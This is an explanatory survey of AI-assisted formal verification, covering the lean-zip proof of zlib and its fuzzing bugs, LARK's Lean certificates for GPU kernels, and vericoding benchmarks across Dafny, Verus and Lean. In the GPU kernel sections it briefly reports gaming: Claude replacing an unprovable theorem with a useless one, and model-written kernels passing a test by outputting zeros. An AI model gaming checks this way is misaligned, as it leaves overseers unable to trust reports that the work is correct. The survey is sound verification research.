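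For simpler software, an agent can also write the specification. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 build a simulator for a basic RISC-V processor and write and prove its core in Rocq. The agent finished in 30 minutes without human intervention. The invariants were simple; one was that the processor always has 32 registers. A language model also wrote the 265 tests for the finished program, so the main human contribution was the written requirements.

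## lean-zip: a compression program written and proved by AI

Agents can also rewrite software that people already use and prove the new version correct. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Two months later, a security test of the new program, lean-zip, found two bugs, both in code the proofs did not cover.

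### Rewriting zlib

zlib is a C library that makes data smaller without losing any of it. Web traffic and PNG images depend on it, among much else. Its core method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy, so `abcabcabc` becomes `abc` followed by an instruction to go back three bytes and copy six. It also gives common symbols shorter bit patterns than rare ones, which is called Huffman coding.

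De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, and that it passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved its main properties as theorems. A faster version, with a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura wrote in February. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the project took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

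Morrison used an ordinary Claude model with no special tools and gave it little guidance. De Moura doesn't say how much of that guidance went into choosing the theorems. zlib was also a good starting point because it has a clear published specification and a test suite, and does one thing at a time. De Moura notes that a database or distributed system would be harder.

### Reading the theorem

The main theorem is short. With some of the names simplified, it reads:

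```
theorem zlib_round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

`data` is any sequence of bytes. `level` is any whole number from 0 to 255. Users normally pick a compression level from 0 to 9, where higher levels take longer and usually give smaller files, so the theorem covers all of these levels. `small` is the condition that the data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gibibyte.

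The last line is the claim. `compress` turns the data into compressed bytes, and `decompressSingle` takes those bytes as input. Decompression can fail, so its result is either an error or `.ok` with some bytes. The equation therefore rules out an error as well as a wrong answer.

The size limit is needed only because Claude's proof used fuel, a limited supply of steps like the one in the compiler proof. The limit guarantees that the fuel is enough. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By June 2026, Lean's developers were presenting a version without it, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits. Such a maximum is also useful because, without one, a small malicious file can expand until it fills the computer's memory.

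Public descriptions were less precise about the limit. In *Lean* (2026), the slides for a March talk, de Moura summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input," but the theorem did not cover a two-gigabyte file at the time.

### A program that satisfies the theorem without compressing

The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller. Here is a complete program with its own round-trip theorem:

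```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged. The proof is a single word, `rfl`, which tells Lean that the two sides are equal by definition. This theorem doesn't even need a size limit. A program that wrote every byte twice, and dropped every second byte when decompressing, would also have a true round-trip theorem, although its compressed files would be twice as long as the originals.

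No lossless compressor can shorten every input, so a specification can't require that. For example, there are four strings of two bits but only three shorter strings (`0`, `1` and the empty string). Two of the four would have to share a compressed form, and the decompressor couldn't tell them apart. The same argument applies to any length. A specification could instead limit how much a file may grow, or require a small output for certain inputs, such as a long run of the same byte.

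A round-trip theorem also doesn't ensure that other programs can read the files. Suppose the compressor recorded every distance one byte too long, and the decompressor subtracted one. The two mistakes would cancel and the theorem would hold, but every other zlib program would decode the files incorrectly or reject them.

The theorem covers `decompressSingle` only on data that lean-zip compressed. DEFLATE allows many encodings of the same data, and other compressors produce different ones. A decompressor could fail on every file from those compressors and still satisfy the theorem.

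lean-zip has more than this one theorem. Its proofs also cover parts such as the Huffman codes and a checksum, and the zlib tests give some evidence that it follows the standard. De Moura describes the tests as confirming that the two versions behave alike, but they can do so only for the inputs they contain.

A stronger theorem would state that the program meets a formal specification of DEFLATE. Senjak (2018) wrote one in Rocq for a doctoral thesis. The published standard is in ordinary language, so Senjak checked the specification by testing it on a standard collection of files.

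### Speed, memory and the original library

The theorem specifies only which bytes the program returns, so it doesn't limit how long the program takes. Lean updates an array in place if nothing else in the program refers to it, and otherwise copies it first. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) warns that a small edit can leave an extra reference to a large array and ruin a program's performance. The theorem would still hold after such an edit, because the extra copying doesn't change the output.

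Lean-zip inspired ImperialViolet's author to write a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and to have language models prove properties of it. The decoder was ten times slower than the standard tool. Speed could decide whether anyone adopts verified compression. *Formally verifying zlib* (Cuoq, 2012) quotes the computer scientist John Regehr, who would have been happy to install a proved-correct gzip "as long as it was respectably fast".

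The theorem doesn't limit memory use either. In Lean's logic a byte array can have any size, but a real computer can run out of memory while the program is running. Hillel Wayne's newsletter *Computer Things* lists sufficient memory among the usual assumptions behind verified code.

lean-zip also does more than compress data. According to Morrison's README for *lean-zip*, it can read and write tar and ZIP archives, which hold many files. The README warns that a local attacker could redirect an extracted file by replacing a directory at the right moment. A theorem about bytes in memory has no bearing on attacks like this.

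The theorem covers the new Lean code but not zlib, the C library that runs on people's machines, which still has bugs. In February 2026, 7ASecurity (2026) completed an audit of zlib that produced ten security findings, one rated high. The zlib home page, Roelofs and Adler's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists more than a dozen further security fixes in version 1.4, released that November. One fix stopped a function from writing up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 found another of the bugs. The lean-zip package also includes an interface to the C library, so a program can use lean-zip and still run unverified C code.

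A Lean version can still help check production code in another language. Amazon does this with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Pant reports that the company runs about 100 million random tests a night to compare Cedar's Rust code with a Lean model. The tests can reveal disagreements, but they don't prove there are none.

### Gopinathan's fuzzing test

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) describes using a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip in April 2026. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to make it fail. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would stop early if the code was labeled as verified. Gopinathan also removed the interface to the C library, so that any bug would be in the Lean version.

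The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, targeting compression, decompression, and the extraction of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib, and used tools that detect memory errors even when the program doesn't crash. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but four inputs had crashed the program. Gopinathan traced the crashes to two bugs.

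One was a denial of service in the archive parser, the code that reads a ZIP file's structure. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip passed this number to the function that reads from disk without checking it against the archive's size. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) would therefore make lean-zip try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first. No theorem covered lean-zip's parser, even before Gopinathan removed the proofs.

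The other bug was more serious, and it was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It computed the sum in 64 bits, where numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a ZIP file claimed the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was

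24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the file to fill the array with up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Anything it read went past the end of the reserved space. Attackers can sometimes use a buffer overflow like this to take control of a program.

The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a five-line program unrelated to compression could trigger it. Lean 4.29.1 fixed it on 14 April, and the developers released the same fix for Lean 4.28 that day. An impossible memory request now causes an out-of-memory error, which is much safer than an overflow, but lean-zip's parser still needs its own check to reject the file gracefully.

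### Why the proofs missed the overflow

A proof about a Lean program treats a byte array as a mathematical object, but the compiler replaces that object with memory and calls to C++ functions. The proof therefore applies to the running program only if those functions behave as they are modeled in Lean's logic.

Compiled Lean functions sometimes return a different answer from their definitions instead of crashing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. By definition, the function should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an enormously large position, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A program proved correct using the definition could therefore still have given wrong output when compiled.

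The security company used the mismatch to produce a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This worked only because the proof used `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code and adds an axiom that `#print axioms` lists. The kernel was not at fault in this case or in Gopinathan's. A kernel bug, by contrast, could make Lean accept a false theorem with no extra axiom listed as a warning.

### Whether "proved correct" was accurate

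Gopinathan's test can count as a success for verification, because the agent found no bugs in compression and decompression, the parts the proofs covered. Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 study that tested CompCert, the verified C compiler, and found bugs only in its unverified parts. Fixing the runtime and the parser doesn't require changing lean-zip's main theorem, which was true all along. Some readers therefore objected to Gopinathan's title, which suggests that Lean accepted a bad proof.

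The test is weaker evidence for the theorems than it appears. The fuzzers mostly tested for crashes and memory errors on malformed files, while the main theorem is about files that lean-zip compressed itself. Much of the protection against memory errors comes from the Lean language. C allows a program to read past the end of an array, but ordinary Lean code must either check the position at run time or include a proof that it is valid. The agent also found no memory errors in the archive parser's code, which had no theorems about it. A version of lean-zip without proofs might have done about as well in this test.

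Users, however, can't easily tell which parts of the program are verified. They run all of it, so a ZIP file that crashes it or lets an attacker in affects them the same way whether the fault is in the parser or the runtime. Gopinathan, a researcher who works on proofs, took the announcement of lean-zip to mean that the program was verified from end to end and free of implementation bugs. Other people will probably read it the same way.

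The theorem was accurate, but "the code is correct" described it too broadly. A better description would name the verified functions and what Claude proved about them. lean-zip could also have a theorem about its parser, such as one stating that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains. This property is easy to state once someone has seen the bug, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

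Theorems about lean-zip can't remove the need to trust Lean's runtime, but developers can rely on it less. SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, uses its own translator to produce the code Amazon runs, so users must trust the translator instead of Lean's compiler. The blog ImperialViolet describes an attempt to replace Lean functions with fast machine code and prove the two equivalent. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several language models could extend it to larger ones.

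## GPU kernels: checking each program against a theorem fixed in advance

lean-zip was a single program that needed proving once. Other software needs a new check far more often, because models keep writing new versions of it. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor as thousands of parallel threads, each handling its own part of the data. To double every number in a list, for example, thread 7 reads number 7, doubles it and writes the result to position 7.

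Large language models spend nearly all their computation on a few dozen of these operations, such as matrix multiplication. As Vu and Tan explain in *Racer* (2026), programmers still rewrite the operations constantly because each new chip, number format and use needs its own fast version. Language models now do some of this work. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system that searches through hundreds of candidates for each GPU kernel, and the paper reports better performance than human experts achieved. But *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on operations from real AI services, and none matched the GPU kernels already in use.

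Every new version of a GPU kernel must compute the same function as the one it replaces. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that proves this equivalence in Lean for each program separately. The theorem comes from the task, so the agents that write the proof can't change it.

### Errors that tests miss

The usual check runs the new program and a trusted reference on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. It has to tolerate small differences, because two correct programs can round differently. Vu and Tan examined 2,408 GPU kernels from public libraries with a tool that compares formulas instead of numbers, and found 82 bugs. Four of them show what tests can miss:

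- A function should have turned every number from −0.5 to 0.5 into zero, but it left 0.5 itself unchanged. Random inputs almost never hit that exact value.
- A program added its results to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero. The answer was right whenever the cell already contained zero, which is common during testing.
- A program with 64 results to write wrote 4,096 values. The first 64 were correct, and tests don't inspect the memory after them.
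- A program had to recover a variance v from the stored number 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant. Squaring and inverting gives v + ε, so the program should have subtracted ε, but it added ε instead. The error of 2ε was within the tolerance.

Vu and Tan estimate that comparing outputs on every possible input would still reveal only 47 of the 82 bugs.

Even a program that does no work can pass a test that allows a tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two model-written GPU kernels that passed a benchmark's test this way, because the correct outputs were so close to zero that an array of zeros was within the tolerance.

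Better tests catch more errors. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested nine programs with planted errors on a wider range of inputs and caught all nine, with no false alarms on 15 correct programs. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) applied stricter checks to 2,638 model-written kernels that had passed their original tests. Of these, 39.5% failed no matter how much numerical error was tolerated. Most of the failures involved infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0), which may never arise in normal use. Without the check involving these values, 8.7% failed.

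Some errors depend on timing rather than on the input. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. A program with a data race can pass every test and fail later.

### Where the theorem comes from

Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. LARK needs a Lean version of this program and a Lean model of the GPU that defines its memory, its threads and the effect of each instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared every instruction's definition with a real GPU on random inputs and found one mistake, an instruction they had defined as e^x that actually computes 2^x.

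The task also lists the program's arguments, including which arrays are inputs and outputs and how they are laid out in memory. Fixed definitions turn this list into a theorem. For a GPU kernel K and a reference S, it has this form:

For every input x and every starting state σ, if In(σ, x) holds, then K started from σ finishes without a fault, and Out(K(σ)) = S(x).

In(σ, x) means that the memory in state σ holds x in the right places, and Out reads the result from the output arrays. The rest of the memory in σ can contain anything, so a program that relies on one of those cells containing zero doesn't satisfy the theorem. A separate proof, done once for all tasks, shows that every input x has a state σ satisfying In(σ, x), so the theorem can't be true only because its assumptions are contradictory.

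When Claude couldn't prove a theorem in the compiler project, it replaced the theorem with a useless one. LARK's agents can't do that, because the system generates the theorem statement and accepts only a proof of it.

### From program to certificate

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the process with a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. Its threads copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the slabs, and move on to the next pair.

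An ordinary program, not a language model, first translates the PTX text into Lean data. It then converts the data back into text and stops unless the result matches the original byte for byte. It also rejects any PTX program with an instruction that the Lean model doesn't cover.

LARK then has to prove that there are no data races. Real threads run at the same time, but the Lean model runs them one after another to keep the proof manageable. The two give the same result if no thread uses a location that another thread writes to between two barriers. A barrier is a point that all threads in a group must reach before any of them can continue. A faulty version of the example lacks a barrier at the end of the loop, so one thread can load the next slab while another is still reading the current one. The program can still pass tests if the reads happen to finish first. In LARK the proof fails,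 and the counterexample identifies two threads that use the same cell.

The translated program is still a long list of instructions, and nothing in it corresponds to a matrix. An agent therefore reorganises it into segments and loops, and proves in Lean that the reorganised version behaves exactly like the original. Agents can then reason about one pass through a loop and extend the result to all passes by induction.

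Finally, agents prove that the reorganised program computes the reference function. As in Aria, they receive Lean's errors and try again. LARK issues a certificate only if the proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. The certificate is a separate Lean project that anyone can recheck without LARK.

If the agent makes a mistake in the reorganisation, the proof that the two versions match can't succeed. GPT-6 Luna made such mistakes in two runs, and neither produced a certificate.

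### What the certificate proves and assumes

A certificate establishes four things about a program:

- Its output equals the reference's output for every input of the specified size, if all arithmetic is exact.
- It has no data races.
- It never causes a fault in the Lean model, for example by reading a value that nobody has set.
- It always finishes.

The assumptions are mostly the same for every program. Users must trust Lean, the model of the GPU, and the task's description of how the program will run. They must also trust a standard result that race-free programs give the same answer in any order of execution. Zhang and colleagues take this result from the literature instead of proving it in Lean.

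The Lean version of the PyTorch reference needs the most care, because agents help write it and random tests are the only evidence that it is correct. But all programs written for a task share the same Lean version, so one careful review can cover hundreds of candidates.

The program's generator can also supply the expected number of threads and the exact constants that the program's rounded numbers stand for. Lean can't check either of these, and LARK reports both with the certificate.

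The Lean model has unlimited memory, so the theorem doesn't rule out writes past the end of an array, such as the writes of extra values in Vu and Tan's third example.

### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

GPUs store most numbers in a limited number of bits and round the results. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers that can be stored near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million again, and subtracting 100 million leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1, which is what exact arithmetic gives in either order.

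This simplification is useful because fast GPU kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference. LARK can prove that such a kernel computes the right function, but the proof doesn't bound the rounding error or account for overflow. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format used in LARK's benchmark tasks is 65,504, so squaring 300 in that format gives infinity instead of 90,000.

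Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to an ordinary test with a tolerance. The proof makes this test more informative because the test no longer has to distinguish wrong formulas from rounding. For example, a program that adds ε instead of subtracting it would fail the proof check, however small the numerical error.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) instead proved equivalence in Lean for 32-bit numbers as the hardware rounds them. Their system rejected a program that returned −0 where the reference returns +0, and another that discarded a NaN the reference would have kept. Neither difference exists in exact arithmetic. With Claude Opus 5, they proved equivalence for all 30 of their benchmark problems, and 22 also passed a separate check for memory errors and data races.

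The disadvantage is that a program must follow the reference's arithmetic closely. The specification for matrix multiplication includes the order of addition, so reordering a sum for speed can make the theorem false. Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast GPU kernels. A theorem that bounds the rounding error would be more useful for fast kernels, but neither system proves one.

### Which programs received certificates

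Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 single operations from a benchmark called KernelCraft. They generated each program once in PTX, once in NVIDIA's CUDA and once in AMD's HIP, then had four models try to prove the same programs correct:

| Model writing the proofs | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
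| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

All four models succeeded on operations that treat each number separately. Only GLM 5.3 could handle matrix multiplication and convolution, and no model proved one particular type of convolution in any language. Of five harder tasks that combine several operations, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all and GLM 5.3 proved one. The failures occurred because agents gave up or ran out of attempts or money, not because the programs had errors, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that a program is wrong.

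The researchers also made 42 faulty versions of certified programs by changing one thing in each, such as an operator or a barrier. LARK certified none of them. This alone is weak evidence, because a system that could prove nothing would also certify none. But LARK also gave a reason for each rejection, finding, for instance, that 18 of the programs computed a different function.

LARK then certified nine of ten GPU kernels from public libraries, after people adapted them to fit the system. In eight of the nine, the adaptation also changed what the program does. For example, one lost the step that unpacks compressed 4-bit weights. The certificates apply to the adapted programs, so they are only partial evidence about the code that people run.

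The tenth program, from the llm.c library, had a data race that input-output tests could not reveal. One thread read a cell that another thread could be writing to, then discarded the value. The race was harmless, but LARK rejects all data races because its model depends on their absence. The program received a certificate after a one-line correction.

### Cost and remaining limits

With GLM 5.3, each certificate for a single operation in PTX or CUDA cost about $73, including failed attempts. DeepSeek's certificates cost $39 each, but it proved only the easiest programs. The spending limit for the harder tasks was $100 or $200 per program. For a given model, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the program's length.

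Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification can keep pace with generation. At these prices, that seems true only for programs that somebody has already selected. Certifying 300 candidates at $73 each would cost about $22,000, so it makes more sense to narrow them down with tests and certify only the program that will be used.

Vu and Tan's tool, also called Racer, is much cheaper to run because it doesn't need agents to write proofs. It turns each output into a formula and uses algebra software to compare the formula with the reference's. This took an average of 5.5 seconds in a sample of 38 correct programs. For 1,698 of the 2,408 GPU kernels, Racer found the kernel equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations it tried. Like LARK, it assumes exact arithmetic. Its users must also trust Racer and the algebra software, whereas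 Lean checks LARK's proofs. Racer is better for finding bugs in a large library, and LARK is better for a program that needs a proof others can recheck.

LARK can't yet check many of the fastest GPU kernels. It rejects programs that copy data in the background while they calculate, and those that use atomic operations, which let several threads safely update the same cell. It also doesn't support 8-bit numbers or a 16-bit format called bf16. For multiplying batches of matrices, NVIDIA's own library, which uses hardware features that LARK doesn't support, was faster than the benchmark's PTX and CUDA programs. Neither of those programs received a certificate. Zhang and colleagues expect that they can add these features by defining more instructions and generating more lemmas.

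### ProofWright and annotations that need hand-checking

A year before LARK, *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) had agents annotate GPU kernels so that VerCors, an automated verifier for parallel programs, could check them. The annotations give each thread permission to use certain memory locations. A thread needs the full permission for a location to write to it, but only a fraction to read it. The fractions for one location can never add up to more than one, so while one thread has permission to write to a location, no other thread can read or write to it.

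This method can find errors that tests miss. In one example, a program that GPT-4.1 wrote had passed repeated tests. The program processes numbers in groups of four, and if the length of the input isn't a multiple of four, several threads can write the same leftover result.

Agents using VerCors proved 74 of 100 benchmark programs free of memory errors and data races, in about three minutes each on average. The memory errors include writes past the end of an array, which LARK's theorem doesn't cover. But the agent also writes the conditions under which the program is safe, and these can be narrower than necessary, such as requiring exactly 256 threads per block. Chatterjee and colleagues checked that the conditions were not trivially impossible to satisfy, but not that they were as broad as possible.

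ProofWright proved the computed function correct for only 14 programs, all simple ones in which each thread produces one result. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch reference into Rocq, and an agent proves that another formula is equivalent to the translation. The agent then rewrites that formula as a VerCors annotation, and VerCors checks the GPU program against it. No tool checks that the annotation matches the formula, so the researchers compared them by hand.

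An example in the paper shows how this step can go wrong. The operation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the agent correctly proved in Rocq that it equals (x + |x|)/2. The printed annotation and the GPU kernel both have x + |x|/2 instead. For x = 2, this formula gives 3 when the result should be 2. The mistake may be only a misprint, but VerCors could not have caught it, because the program and the annotation agree.

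In LARK, the same mistake in a GPU kernel would make the theorem false, because the theorem compares the program's output directly with the reference. A mistake in the Lean version of the reference could still go unnoticed, so people have to check that version once for each task, whereas ProofWright needs a check for every program.

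## Benchmarks in Dafny, Verus and Lean: how success depends on the verifier

LARK's agents wrote proofs about existing GPU kernels. Often a programmer has only a specification and needs the code too. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as having a model write a program from a formal specification, along with whatever proof the verifier needs. The name contrasts with vibe coding, where a model writes code from a loose description and nobody proves anything about it.

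In 2025, models did far better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. Results from late 2026 suggest that the gap was due more to the models and their harnesses than to the verifiers.

### One task in three languages

Suppose we have a sorted list `a` and want the first position that holds a number of at least `t`. For the list 2, 5, 5, 9 and t = 5, the answer is 1, because positions count from 0. *AlgoVeri* includes this task in all three languages. A simplified Dafny version looks like this:

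```
method LowerBound(a: seq<int>, t: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures 0 <= r <= |a|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> a[i] < t
  ensures forall i :: r <= i < |a| ==> a[i] >= t
{
  r := 0;
  while r < |a| && a[r] < t
    invariant 0 <= r <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> a[i] < t
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The benchmark supplies everything above the first brace. The `requires` line is a precondition that the list is sorted (`|a|` is its length). The `ensures` lines are postconditions that every number before position r is below t and every number from r onwards is at least t. The model writes the rest, which is mostly ordinary code, but the two loop invariants are there only for the verifier.

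The verifier needs the invariants because it can't run the loop for a list of unknown length. The only facts it has about r after the loop are that the invariants hold and the loop condition is false. Without the second invariant, these facts would allow r = 3 in the example. The loop condition is false there because a[3] is 9, but r = 3 is the wrong answer because a[1] is already 5.

With the invariants in place, Dafny and its SMT solver complete the proof without further help from the model. As in the earlier array search, they check that the invariants hold at the start and after every pass. They also check that the program never reads past the end of the list, and that the loop must stop because |a| − r shrinks by one with each pass. They use the list's sorted order to show that if the loop stops at a number that is at least t, every later number is too.

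The Verus version in *AlgoVeri* uses much the same idea but is longer. Its invariants repeat that the list is sorted, and its proof converts machine integers into mathematical ones and spells out the argument about the later numbers. The Lean version replaces the loop with a recursive function. The `omega` tactic handles the arithmetic, but the model has to split the proof into cases and cite by name the lemma that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z.

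### The 2025 baseline

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many came from earlier benchmarks, and language models translated a large share of them from one language to another. The researchers tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

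| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The first row gives the headline rates, which combine the models' results. No single model reached those rates, and a user would need up to 45 attempts per task to match them.

The tasks also differed between languages. A quarter of the Lean tasks in the main comparison came from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, and relied on a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs. The nine models together solved 7.6% of these tasks, compared with 55.8% of the corresponding Verus tasks. Without the NumPy tasks, the pooled rates would be about 40% in Verus and 33% in Lean, so the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 7. Dafny's rate would still be about 80%.

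The same problem can be harder in one language than in another. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but a Verus program normally uses machine integers, so its proof must also show that they never overflow.

### The same 77 algorithms in each language

*AlgoVeri*, from February 2026, is a better comparison because experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures. Many are harder than the 2025 tasks. To prove that insertion into a balanced tree is correct, for example, a model must show that the whole tree stays balanced. These are the results for three of the models, after a language-model judge had removed some solutions that the verifier accepted:

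| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 repair rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 repair rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ten runs of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Every model did best in Dafny. Whether models did better in Verus or Lean varied, and some of the differences were small. GPT-OSS, for example, solved eight algorithms in Verus and eleven in Lean. The comparison may also be unfair to Lean, because the researchers sometimes wrote specifications in a style that is unnatural in Lean to keep them equivalent across the languages. They acknowledge that this makes the Lean tasks harder.

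In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof itself. In Verus, those errors continued through all 15 rounds, probably because the code must follow both Rust's rules and Verus's, and models have seen little Verus code in training. In Lean, Gemini kept citing lemmas that don't exist, as the models did on seL4.

Repair using the verifier's error messages nearly tripled Gemini's success rate in Dafny. GPT-OSS stopped improving after about three rounds of repair, and it did no better with repair than with the same number of fresh attempts.

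### Separating code, specifications and proofs

A failed vericoding attempt doesn't show whether the model had trouble with the code or the proof. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, therefore tested these skills separately, along with the writing of specifications. Their benchmark contains 1,006 problems from programming competitions, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on each of these tasks, with one attempt per problem:

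| What the model writes | What it receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Description in ordinary language | 97.51% |
| Specification | Description in ordinary language | 57.16% |
| Proof | Correct specification and code | 13.82% |
| All three | Description in ordinary language | 6.76% |

Proofs were the main obstacle. The first three rates multiply to 7.7%, so the end-to-end score is close to what we would expect if the three parts failed independently.

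Models had trouble with specifications even when they didn't have to write them. GPT-5.5's score on code fell from 97.51% to 84.49% when it received the formal specification along with the description. A common mistake was to copy Verus's `int` and `nat` types into the program, although they exist only for specifications and proofs.

The proof score of 13.82% is for attempts without feedback. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues also compared ten fresh attempts with ten rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of the problems with one attempt and 20.5% with ten, far below the 67% expected if the attempts were independent. With ten rounds of repair, it proved 48.5%.

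### More attempts and better tools

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) selected 423 Lean tasks from the 2025 benchmark, leaving out groups whose specifications seemed less reliable. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them in the original harness, with five attempts and no reasoning before answering. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks a year earlier, so the newer model seemed to bring little improvement.

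Yao then changed the harness so that GPT-5.4 could reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Mathlib for lemmas. It solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten model calls and 95.0% with 50. Yao made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But GPT-5.4 searched Mathlib often, about five times for every proof it submitted in the first ten calls.

A low limit on attempts can also make solvable tasks look impossible. In the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 tasks after 20 calls and 42 after 30.

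The thesis's main question was whether tree search could do better than this agent. In Yao's first design, a parent agent proposed several proof strategies, subagents tried them, and the parent chose which partial proof to build on. This design solved 67.8%, far less than the ordinary agent solved with the same limit of 50 calls. Each new subagent started without the results of earlier searches and spent much of its time looking up lemmas again.

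Letting subagents inherit earlier conversations, along with other changes, raised the rate to 88.2%. On the large-number tasks, this version was slightly ahead after 20 calls, solving 35.5% against 32.3% for the ordinary agent, and it used fewer tokens. After 50 calls it was well behind, at 72.6% against 87.1%. Yao attributes this to branching, which helps a model find a workable strategy but interrupts the long, continuous work that some strategies need.

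### The gap in late 2026

By October 2026, proofs were no longer the main obstacle on VeriContest. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used their company's tool, Rust-Prover, to translate the benchmark's Rust programs and specifications into Lean. The version of the benchmark they used had 1,007 problems, which became 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

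Opus 5.5 also tried the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten rounds. For the problems in both tests, the median time was 8.8 minutes per theorem in Lean and 6.1 minutes per problem in Verus.

The two tests weren't equally difficult for the model. In Lean, it had tools, worked examples and unlimited practice runs between official checks, while in Verus it had only the verifier's error messages. But the Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, although the model could have remembered an invariant from a Verus proof and used it in Lean.

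Despite these differences, the results suggest why Dafny had such a large lead in 2025. Its solver fills in steps that a model would otherwise have to write, which helps most when the model gets few attempts and can't look up lemmas. A newer agent with good tools can write those steps itself. Newer models also do better with the same harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of a set of ten of the Lean theorems at any reasoning setting, while Haiku 5.5 proved eight at its lowest setting and all ten at every higher one.

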